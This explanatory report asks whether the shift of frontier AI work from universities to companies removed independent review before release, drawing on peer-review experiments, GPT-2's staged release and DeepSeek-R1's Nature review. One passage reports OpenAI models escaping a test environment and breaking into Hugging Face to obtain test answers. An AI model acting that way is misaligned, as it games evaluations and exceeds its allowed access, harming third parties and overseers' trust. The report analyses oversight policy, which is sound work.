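# Did the move of frontier AI research from universities to companies remove an independent check before release?

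## The claim, and what would count as an independent check

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts the program's numerical settings, often many billions of them, to fit a very large body of text, images or other data. In the early 2010s, university laboratories built most of the largest models. Companies now build nearly all of them, and the same companies test the models and decide when to release them to the public. Several researchers and campaigners believe this move removed scrutiny by people with no stake in the model. Whether outsiders ever had a regular chance to examine AI systems before release is a historical question, but it also matters for policy because restoring an old arrangement is different from creating a new one.

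The path from an idea to a product has four steps. In research, people work out methods, such as a new design for the network or a cheaper way to train it. In training, they use computing power to build a particular model. Testing measures what the model can do and how it goes wrong, often with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Release makes the model available to people outside the organisation that trained it. A company can offer the model as a service that runs on its own computers, or publish the weights (the trained settings) so that anyone can download and run a copy. This choice affects any later check, because the company can alter or switch off a service but cannot recall downloaded copies.

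The steps overlap in practice. Developers test during training as well as after it, and they often use a model for their own work before anyone else can use it, which is called internal use. "Developer" here means the organisation that trains the model, today nearly always a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside examination of AI companies, also counts companies that greatly extend an existing model, for instance by training it further or giving it tools. It defines frontier AI by what systems can do rather than by the money or computing power used to build them, because capability is more closely related to the risks. A frontier model is thus a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Models lose this label quickly. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in 2019, was a frontier model then but is far behind the frontier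 now.

### Who makes the claim

The strongest form of the claim is that independent experts used to examine AI systems before release and that the move to companies ended this. Most writing about the move makes a narrower claim.

The bluntest version of the claim comes from a weak source, the newsletter writer jeibros, who writes in *The Last Experiment* that peer review in AI "has been replaced by well-coordinated press releases". In peer review, independent specialists assess a research paper, overseen by an editor or a conference committee. jeibros mainly complains that nobody outside a few companies can afford to repeat the training of a large model, so nobody can verify what the companies report. The essay gives no example of reviewers delaying a product.

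Among researchers, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) come closest to making this claim, in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. They expect that academia "will likely play a smaller role in providing critical evaluation and scrutiny". They argue that training a large model costs more than universities can pay, so companies come to dominate the work. Companies have commercial reasons to keep models, code and data to themselves, and scrutiny declines because outsiders cannot test the models properly without them. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that companies can examine some of their own work, since a company can watch how a system behaves at scale, among real users, and gains from finding faults that would spoil the product. But they doubt that this is enough, because customers understand the risks poorly, some harms are spread so thinly that no company pays for them, and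 the first company to market may gain the most. They propose third-party audits as a partial substitute for academic scrutiny.

Others describe a loss of oversight or balance in general, or the threat of one. Neil Thompson and Nur Ahmed conclude in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* that academics "have lost their ability to be a publicly-minded counterweight". Chesterman and Loy (2026) write in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the concentration of talent, data and computing power in a few firms "accelerates deployment but weakens oversight" in the short term. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (March 2026) that the departure of researchers to industry threatens universities' role in "providing independent critique and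 ethical scrutiny". None of these writers says that the scrutiny took place before release, or describes a university or a journal with the power to keep a model from the public.

Other writers make a claim only about the present. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object that "the same organizations building the models are also deciding what counts as passing". Andrew Freedman heads the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. They support a bill in the US Congress that would license outside verifiers. They contrast AI with aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where someone other than the maker has a say, but not with an earlier period of AI. Their argument could therefore hold even if AI never had an independent check.

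### Three conditions

An independent stage of evaluation requires that someone other than the developer does the checking, that the check comes before release, and that its result can affect the release. A damning study published a year after a product's launch is a form of scrutiny, but it comes too late to meet this definition.

The requirement that the checker is not the developer applies to universities as much as to companies. A professor who trains a model and then reports its scores is not an independent checker either. Academia could supply specialists who had not built the system and were not paid by those who had. Pay matters because an employer can dismiss a researcher. Besiroglu and colleagues point to a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and co-authors on the dangers of large language models, after which Google reportedly dismissed one of the co-authors it employed. Working for a separate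 organisation does not guarantee independence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluators typically come in because a developer has invited them or is paying them. The developer also controls the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs, so it can largely decide what the evaluators test, how the results are read and how much of them the public sees. Kalkar and several co-authors work for organisations in the evaluation field and so have an interest in its growth, but the dependence they describe follows from the developer's control of the information.

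Kalkar and colleagues list four points at which outsiders can check a system: a model before release, a product built on that model, a deployment in a particular setting, and the system once people are using it. They want checks to continue after release because a finding about one version becomes out of date when the system changes. But a check before release can catch a fault before anyone outside the developer depends on the model and, if the developer plans to publish the weights, while there is still only one copy to fix.

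A check before release can still come after a model has caused harm. In July 2026, as Freedman and Hadfield recount, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. One of those models was already public, but another was still in testing, so a check just before its release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

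Checks differ in how much they can affect a release. The strongest is a binding check, an evaluation whose result can, by rule, delay, change or stop a release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, describes one in which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the release of a potentially high-risk model. If the tests did not show the model to be acceptably safe, the regulators could demand more tests, safeguards or training. With the weakest checks, outsiders report what they find and the developer is free to decide how to respond.

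GPT-2 was an intermediate case. During 2019 OpenAI released the model in stages, smaller versions first, while working with outside partners who studied it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, says the findings from this process gave the company the confidence to release the largest version. Outsiders therefore had some influence before the full release, but OpenAI had chosen the procedure, and no rule required it to wait for their findings or to act on unfavourable ones.

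The check on another model met one condition but failed the other two. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in written steps, and published its weights. A preprint (a paper made public without peer review) described how DeepSeek had trained it. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025. AI researchers seldom wait for peer review. They cite preprints and build on them, often before any outsider has checked the work carefully, according to an essay from Bucknell University on the practice. *Nature*'s reviewers did not work for DeepSeek, so their check was independent. But it ended about eight months after the release, when people around the world had already downloaded the model. The reviewers could ask for changes to the article but could not delay the model's release.

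### Three possible answers

If a binding check existed and the move to companies removed it, there should be evidence of a body outside the laboratory that tested systems before users got them, a rule that gave its findings force, and at least a few systems that were delayed or changed as a result. Two candidates are peer review and the tests that US government agencies ran on AI systems. The history is less simple than universities giving way to companies. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), which draws on interviews, archives and publication data, finds that academic and industrial interests in AI were entangled long before the present boom, and that AI relied less than other sciences on peer review to judge progress. After early projects disappointed their funders, the US government steered the field in the 1980s towards benchmarks on tasks of military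 and commercial interest. Benchmarks can rank systems, but a further rule is needed before a low score becomes a reason to keep a system from its users.

Open publication could have served as a partial check even though no one held a veto over release. When a laboratory published its methods, data and code well before anyone turned them into a product, outsiders had the time and means to find faults. On this view, the loss is real, and some evidence supports it. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), an essay by the leaders of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, complains that company laboratories increasingly favour blog posts and product launches over peer-reviewed papers, and that Google DeepMind now holds papers back for six months. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, said in Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*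 (February 2024) that the lack of openness had "put a damper on academic investigations".

Besiroglu and colleagues report that among 94 papers presenting new models at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, all-academic teams published their code about 81 percent of the time. The estimated rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small, and outside testers need more than the code.

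Outsiders may now have less time to check AI work before release, as well as fewer means to do so. Brookings gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. Google researchers published it in 2017 as basic research, and companies built it into their models almost at once. Sometimes publication comes after release. According to *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests. During those weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any.

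Companies moved into frontier research some years before they retreated from openness. Google released its language model BERT openly in 2018, and by 2021 Besiroglu and colleagues could count 65 papers at NeurIPS alone that studied it or models derived from it. If outsiders lost openness, the move out of universities only partly explains the loss, and competition between companies may explain more of it.

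It is also possible that little was lost, because university systems seldom reached the public. AI100's *What should the roles of academia and industry be* (2021), part of a long-running Stanford study of AI by a panel of specialists, notes that advanced technology has traditionally been put to use outside academia. The panel explains that infrastructure, engineering, testing, and checks of robustness and safety all cost more at scale, and that companies with something to sell could most easily bear the expense. It names exceptions, including Duolingo, a language-learning service that academics at Carnegie Mellon University built. Although Chesterman and Loy think oversight has weakened, they add that important research outside universities is nothing new, and cite Bell Labs, the telephone company AT&T's research arm.

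If this view is right, the change was in how many people an unexamined model can affect, and an independent check before release would be a new institution for a new kind of product. Evidence against this view would be university-built systems that were released to many users only after outsiders had tested them.

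## How research, testing and release came to be done by the same companies

For most of the history of AI, a university group could do leading work with ordinary equipment. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, date this period from the 1950s to 2011. Nearly all researchers used the same general-purpose chips, so they competed mainly on ideas. The computing power behind AI projects doubled about every two years as these chips improved, and this predictable improvement made specialized hardware a risky choice.

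In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in recognising what photographs show. The team used a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Neural networks were decades old, but this one ran on graphics chips, which were designed for video games and do the necessary arithmetic much faster. Other researchers took up the method and found that more computing power usually gave better results. Over the following years the computing power behind AI projects doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than tenfold a year, compared with about 40 percent a year before.

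### Computing power, data and staff

Universities could not keep up with this growth in spending. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate that it cost $35 million to train AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that taught itself the board game Go. By comparison, Carnegie Mellon University ran the world's largest robotics laboratory on $90 million a year. In Canada, academics' demand for graphics chips on the national research computing network grew 25-fold in under a decade, and the network could meet only a fifth of it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, as much as all US government agencies outside defence together set aside for AI in 2021.

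Companies also had data that universities lacked, because search engines, shops and social networks collect it as people use them. And they could outbid universities for staff. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020. Professors left too, and by 2018 companies were hiring AI faculty at about eight times the rate of 2006. Ahmed and Wahed think skilled people mattered more in this field than in most of computer science. Researchers did not fully understand why neural networks worked, so much of the skill came from practice and was hard to learn from papers.

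OpenAI's early history shows how strong the financial pressure was. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory so that it could do research without needing to earn a return. In 2019 OpenAI added a company that could pay investors a limited profit because, it said, it needed to spend much more on computing power and staff.

Companies might have gained ground in AI after 2012 even without the new need for computing power. To test this, Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. The rise of neural networks from 2012 had little effect on fields such as software engineering, so they used publication trends in those fields to estimate how many papers each kind of organisation would have published at AI conferences without it. Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than estimated, and the 50 top-ranked universities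 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

The leading universities stayed in AI research, and by this measure they gained almost as much as the companies. But they were also the companies' main research partners, and a professor whose work depends on a company's computers is in a poor position to examine that company's models. The method cannot fully separate the effect of computing power from that of other changes after 2012, such as investors' enthusiasm. Ahmed and Wahed's analysis of the papers' wording gives their explanation some further support, since the large technology companies published more on neural networks than either group of universities did.

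### Who builds the models

Counts of papers understate how far AI research moved to companies. At the leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Companies' share of the ten largest models, averaged over three years, rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Size is measured by the number of parameters, the settings a model learns in training. Among image-recognition models in 2021, those from companies were on average 29 times as large as those from universities.

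Companies still produce most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 for 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from academia. Companies and universities built another five together, and two came from other organisations. OpenAI accounted for 19 of the 95.

The count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, and it depends heavily on what Epoch considers "notable". Its staff choose models by hand, for reasons such as a record result, historical importance or a large number of citations. The database leaves out the many models that universities train every year that meet none of these criteria. A record result on a well-known benchmark now tends to require a large budget, which favours companies. Citations and historical importance take years to show, and Epoch keeps adding older models, so the academic figure for 2025 may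 still rise. Several versions of one company's model can also each count as notable. The ratio of 87 to 1 is therefore good evidence of who builds the models that set records and attract attention, but weak evidence of how much model-building universities do.

Good results are also possible on a small budget. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has almost 90 times as many parameters, but OLMo does about as well on several benchmarks because its builders carefully selected and cleaned their training data.

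The company that trains a model also controls who can test it before release, because until then the model exists only on that company's computers. University laboratories had the same control over their models. But when models were small, another group could read the paper, train its own copy for a modest sum and check whether it behaved as reported. Today few outsiders could afford to do this, and most would lack the instructions. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them, and made that code fully open for only four. In 2020, about as many models had fully open training code as had none released.

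The most common way to release a model in 2025 was through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Developers released 45 of the 95 models this way. Outsiders can question such a model as much as the developer's terms allow, but they cannot examine its internal workings or keep a fixed copy to study.

### From published method to product

The time between the publication of a method and its use in a product also shrank. Neural networks had been in the scientific literature for decades before companies used them widely in products. Google's search engine began using BERT, a language model built on the transformer, in 2019, about two years after the transformer was published. OpenAI released GPT-4 and its technical report on the same day in March 2023. These are individual cases, and some older methods may have moved quickly too. But outsiders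 had no time to examine GPT-4 from its published description before people began to use it.

OpenAI had released GPT-2 far more slowly. It described the model in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. During those nine months, research groups from four institutions studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. A group at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the different versions. Another, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, looked at whether extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. The delay gave outsiders time to publish findings about smaller versions before the largest one came out, though it could not have kept the technology from the public for long, because other developers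 were building similar models.

In March 2025, OpenAI published a post on safety that presented its earlier caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to what the model could do. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

The GPT-4 technical report gave many test results but left out the model's size, its training method, and the data and computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and safety. The safety argument is that a full description would help others build an equally powerful model with fewer precautions. That argument has some merit, but withholding the details means that outsiders must take the developer's word for how it made the model. In 2019, researchers at least knew GPT-2's size and roughly what text it was trained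 on.

Other companies followed. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most demanding models. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training, for instance from the hardware and how long it ran, or from a model's benchmark scores.

### Open laboratories and later limits on publication

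Companies had worked on AI for decades, and for most of the 2010s their laboratories were among the most open in the field. Besides the transformer and BERT, Google gave away TensorFlow, a set of programming tools for neural networks, and Facebook gave away a similar set called PyTorch. Academics everywhere came to rely on both. DeepMind produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures in Sifted, which was more than Stanford or the University of California, Berkeley, and less than only Meta and Google. By then companies had been building nearly all of the largest models for at least a year.

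Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool AI systems or extract secrets from them, joined the laboratory Google Brain in 2018, after his PhD, and remembers it as by far the best place for open research. Google later merged it into DeepMind. In March 2025, Carlini (2025) explained in *Career Update* why he was leaving. Getting approval for a paper had become "considerably more difficult", and he had kept publishing only by pushing ahead whatever the rules were. He does not give details, but a few weeks later seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the *Financial Times*, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said the company wanted to protect its lead over competitors.

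In 2025, Meta similarly required its research laboratory FAIR, which Yann LeCun had co-founded in 2013, to put its work through an additional review before publication. The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company wanted FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which could help competitors. The change bothered LeCun so much that he talked to colleagues about resigning as chief scientist.

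At OpenAI the complaints were about research that might embarrass the company. When Brundage left in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that so many people reviewed the company's publications, from so many angles, that he could not publish on all the subjects he thought important. He added that some limits are reasonable in a company and he had helped to write OpenAI's. In December 2025 the magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative findings from its economists, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quoted a farewell message from one of them, Tom Cunningham, who told colleagues that the team was torn between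 serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Cunningham went to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Much of this evidence comes from former employees or unnamed sources, who are more likely to be unhappy than people who stayed and said nothing. Still, the accounts from three companies agree, and Brundage and Carlini put their names to theirs. The OpenAI cases show that a company can decide which of its researchers' findings reach the public. Because those cases concern policy and economics, they do not show that the company held back the results of safety tests.

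As Carlini understands it, Anthropic, the company he joined, publishes research on safety and security because safety should not be a competitive advantage. It does not publish how it trains its best models or designs its products. Outsiders can learn a good deal from the published research about how models fail in general, but they do not get the details they would need to check a particular model. Carlini had also considered a university post, but chose a company mainly because he could influence the design of frontier models there before their release. Someone with his skills had the best chance of seeing a model early by working for the organisation that built it.

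Many newer AI companies publish no research. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article from *China Science Daily*, describes a preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford on all 317 private AI companies that had reached a value of more than $1 billion by 2025. More than half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. Few of these companies train frontier models. OpenAI, which does, had about 4,500 employees, of whom eight had led five or more papers. Ioannidis did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many companies now prefer because journals are slow. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues in the same article that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify its results. The AI Index figures on training code point to a decline by that standard too.

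In the article, Nur Ahmed, one of the two researchers behind the 2020 conference study, also offers an explanation for the silence. Ahmed points out that a drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it because a patent protects the drug. An AI company usually gains little by disclosing an advance. Google patented parts of the transformer, but according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta, nobody has paid to use them. Companies therefore had more to lose from openness once language models became valuable products than when the models were mainly a subject for research.

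Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing that the findings could reveal trade secrets, have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish.

### What company researchers publish about risks

Companies still publish research on the risks of AI. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six leading US universities. They looked at papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. They divided credit for joint papers among the authors' institutions.

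The companies concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Both mostly concern a model before its release. Research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats people differently by race or income, came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that appear once a system is in use, in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with any of these.

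Academics do more of this work than companies, but still not much. The gap is wider than average on some subjects. Universities published a little over twice as many generative AI papers as the companies overall, but they published 53 on misinformation to the companies' 8, and 53 on medical uses to the companies' 9. The numbers were close on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, with 28 papers from universities and 24 from companies. Customers notice such errors, so companies have a commercial reason to study them.

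A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and the sample leaves out system cards, the reports on tests and risks that developers usually publish with a new model. It also cannot include unpublished company research. Companies published few papers on persuasion, for example, but they could have done much more work on it internally. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that fewer papers came out in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, but also that its researchers now spend more of their time on Gemini, its main product.

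A larger study's findings are less favourable to companies. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) searched about six million peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 for work on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. Of the companies that published AI research, 34.5 percent had published any work of this kind. Company patents rarely cited such work, which suggests that it had little influence on products, although engineers can use an idea without citing it in a patent.

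Strauss and colleagues, by contrast, found that safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. Differences between the studies help reconcile the two results. Strauss and colleagues studied only five leading companies and counted alignment and testing as safety research. Ahmed and colleagues covered every company that held an AI patent and asked mainly about effects on society. They also found a few companies that published as much on these questions as the best universities.

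The companies' papers cover models before release, but the developer's own employees write them. Academics are more independent, but they seldom see a model before the public does. Even then, they lack the most useful evidence, which is the companies' records of how people use their systems and where the systems fail. Academic partners who get access usually need the company's approval to publish. Strauss and colleagues write that other researchers have to rely on incidents already reported in the press and the few collections of chat logs that have become public.

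## What peer review checks, and when

Company researchers still submit papers to peer review, which is usually the check people have in mind when they say that AI research has escaped outside checks. Papers on some of the best-known language models have been peer reviewed. But reviewers assess a description of the research, and others are often using the result before the review is finished.

### From submission to decision

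Machine-learning researchers publish most of their main results at conferences. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who ran the NeurIPS programme in 2021, describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* how the conference handled papers that year. Authors had to submit their papers by 28 May, without their names, and fill in a checklist on matters such as whether others could reproduce the work and how it might affect society. The conference received 9,122 papers, which more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers read. By early August, nearly every paper had at least three reviews. Authors had a week to reply and could continue the discussion after that. Area chairs, each responsible for a group of papers, then recommended decisions to more senior colleagues. Authors learned the outcome on 28 September, four months after the deadline. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter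 of the papers.

Reviewers can ask for a clearer explanation, a missing comparison or another experiment. They work from the text and any code or data the authors attach, and they rarely have access to the running system. Few have time to repeat even a small experiment. If a paper describes a model that took thousands of chips to train, reviewers have to trust the reported results. In 2021, NeurIPS also had 105 ethics reviewers, who read papers flagged for possible harm, but their comments were used only in discussing whether to accept the paper.

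A journal such as *Nature* can demand more, and usually takes longer. An editor decides whether a paper deserves review, chooses specialists to advise on it, and makes the final decision. The editor may send the paper back to the authors more than once for new experiments or data. Nature (2025) announced in June that it would publish the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies with every newly submitted research paper it accepts. Previously, authors could choose whether to publish them. Reports on rejected papers stay private, and NeurIPS publishes them only if the authors agree. The public may therefore never hear about a serious fault that led to a paper's rejection.

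When a journal or conference rejects a paper, the authors lose its endorsement but can submit the same work elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, traced where 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, more than half of all those rejected, ended up. Rejection also has no effect on a product, so a company can keep selling a model after the paper describing it is rejected.

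Authors can also post a preprint on the day they submit, so reviewers may be judging a method that many people already use. This was true even when company laboratories were most open. Google posted its BERT preprint in October 2018 and released the weights the next month, but did not present the reviewed paper at a conference until June 2019. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to selected customers in June 2020, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS that December. Reviewers assessed both papers too late to affect either release.

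### How far reviewers agree

If an evaluation is to hold back a product, its result should not depend much on who carries it out. The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how consistent their own reviewing is. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers into two committees and had each separately judge the same randomly chosen papers, about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9 percent.

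For comparison, suppose that each committee ignored the papers' contents and accepted a share p of them at random. The chance that the first committee accepts a given paper and the second rejects it is p(1 − p). The chance of the reverse is the same, so the two would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of all papers. The real committees accepted roughly a quarter of papers. At that rate, random committees would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5 percent, of papers. The real committees disagreed about 31 percent less often than that.

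The overall rate of disagreement looks fairly low partly because both committees rejected most papers. They agreed much less often on the papers that were accepted. One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other accepted only 22 of those. With different reviewers, about half of the papers at the conference would have been different.

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, again duplicating a tenth of the papers and giving each copy its own reviewers and area chair. The committees did not know about the second copy, but the authors did and had to answer each set of reviews separately. The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers in the analysis, or 23.0 percent. The average acceptance rate was 22.7 percent, and committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35.1 percent (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). As in the earlier experiment,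 one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 figure looks slightly better than the 2014 figure because it counts withdrawn papers as agreements. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the first reviews. Without these, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6 percent, almost the same as in 2014. Reviewing was already inconsistent in 2014, and it did not become noticeably less consistent as submissions grew more than fivefold by 2021.

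Cortes and Lawrence looked for the cause in the scores that reviewers gave in 2014. They treated the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as a sum of three parts:

y(i, j) = f(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)

Here f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and e is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Fitting this model to about 6,000 scores gave a variance of 1.28 for f and 1.27 for e. After correcting for generosity, then, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. The model implies a correlation of 0.50 between the scores of two committees, and the measured correlation was 0.55.

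Much of this disagreement is about taste, because reviewers judge whether a paper is new and interesting as well as whether it is correct. Many papers are also borderline. If near misses in 2021 count as agreement, the rate of disagreement falls to 16.0 percent. Reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best. Among papers accepted in 2014, review scores had no relation to citations seven years later, but among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. A safety check depends more on catching bad cases than on ranking good ones, though citations measure influence and are weak evidence of whether a paper is sound.

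The 2021 results on harm are less encouraging. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers were unsure what to flag. The conference also finally rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one committee of volunteers can easily overlook a problem that another would notice.

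### The review of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 about eight months before *Nature* published the peer-reviewed article on the model, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), on 17 September 2025. Eight specialists reviewed the article, according to *Nature*'s editorial *Bring us your LLMs* (2025). *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news report reprinted in *Scientific American*, describes R1 as "thought to be the first major LLM" (large language model) to go through peer review, although BERT and GPT-3 had already passed conference review. Few developers of a leading model had answered questions from so many outside specialists before, and *Nature* published the exchange.

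The article is mainly about reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. R1 generated many approaches to problems in mathematics and programming, and the training strengthened whatever led to correct answers. The method spread long before the review ended. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 applying reinforcement learning to language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

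One of the reviewers' questions was about contamination, which happens when a model's training data include questions from a test it later takes, so that a high score may partly reflect memory. DeepSeek's team replied in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that they had searched the training text for any run of ten words or symbols that also appeared in a test question or its solution, and had removed whatever matched. In mathematics alone this removed about six million texts. The team conceded that the search could not catch reworded questions, so results on benchmarks from before 2024 might still be too high. They also reported results on newer tests, including the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. It was held the month after R1's release, so R1 could not have seen its questions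 in training.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the reviewers, thought a more basic problem remained. He told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that nobody can tell in general whether a model has worked out an answer or remembered it, so a fixed set of problems cannot measure how well it reasons. He still praised DeepSeek because it "showed its hand", which allowed others to verify and improve the method.

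The reviewers also wanted more about safety. According to the editorial, one gap they pointed out was that the paper didn't estimate how easily someone could build on R1 to make a dangerous model. DeepSeek added a safety report that compares R1 with other models on six public benchmarks. The report also covers the company's own test questions, R1's behaviour in different languages, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Guo and colleagues conclude that R1 by itself is moderately safe, at about the level of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They acknowledge that further training could undo its protections, but the safety report has no section measuring how easy this would be.

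Guo and colleagues rate R1 as much safer when it runs with what they call a risk control system, which searches conversations for suspicious words and passes any matches to another DeepSeek model that judges whether to withdraw the answer. The system protects people who use R1 through DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights gets R1 without it. By September, people had downloaded them 10.9 million times from Hugging Face alone. DeepSeek recommends that others who offer R1 as a service build a similar system, but cannot make them do so. The main lesson in Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) was that openly available models are especially vulnerable to attack, which would have been more useful to know before those downloads.

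In its exchange with reviewers, DeepSeek also addressed a suspicion that it had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. It denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the article, could not be completely sure, but he thought DeepSeek probably had no need to copy because other laboratories had tried the published recipe and got good results. Those laboratories could try it because DeepSeek had described its method in a preprint in January, so on this question the preprint did more for outside scrutiny than the formal review did.

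*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by an AI governance researcher, objects that the article and its 83-page supplement still do not explain where the training data came from, how DeepSeek collected it or whether copyright was a problem. The essay calls the safety evaluation very thorough but says that all the tests were fixed in advance, while real attackers adapt. It also objects that the article never discusses who is responsible when the model produces something harmful.

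Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company on what it discloses, supports the complaint about data. Its first ten questions cover how DeepSeek obtained its training data, such as which websites and licensed collections it used and how it paid the people who prepared examples. DeepSeek scored zero on all ten, even though the Stanford researchers took the *Nature* supplement into account. It got a point for naming the sources of its AI-generated data, which the researchers noted the *Nature* article had made clearer. The reviewers had secured some extra disclosure, but DeepSeek still told outsiders very little about its training data.

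By September the reviewed version of R1 was no longer DeepSeek's latest, because the company had released an update in May.

### *Nature*'s case for reviewing models

In the editorial, Nature invited other companies to follow DeepSeek. It argued that review by independent specialists guards against developers "marking their own homework", for example by reporting only the benchmarks on which their models do well. A company writes its own system card and can leave out whatever it likes, whereas peer reviewers question the authors, who have to answer or change the text. Nature also welcomed other outside scrutiny, such as the tests OpenAI and Anthropic had run on each other's models.

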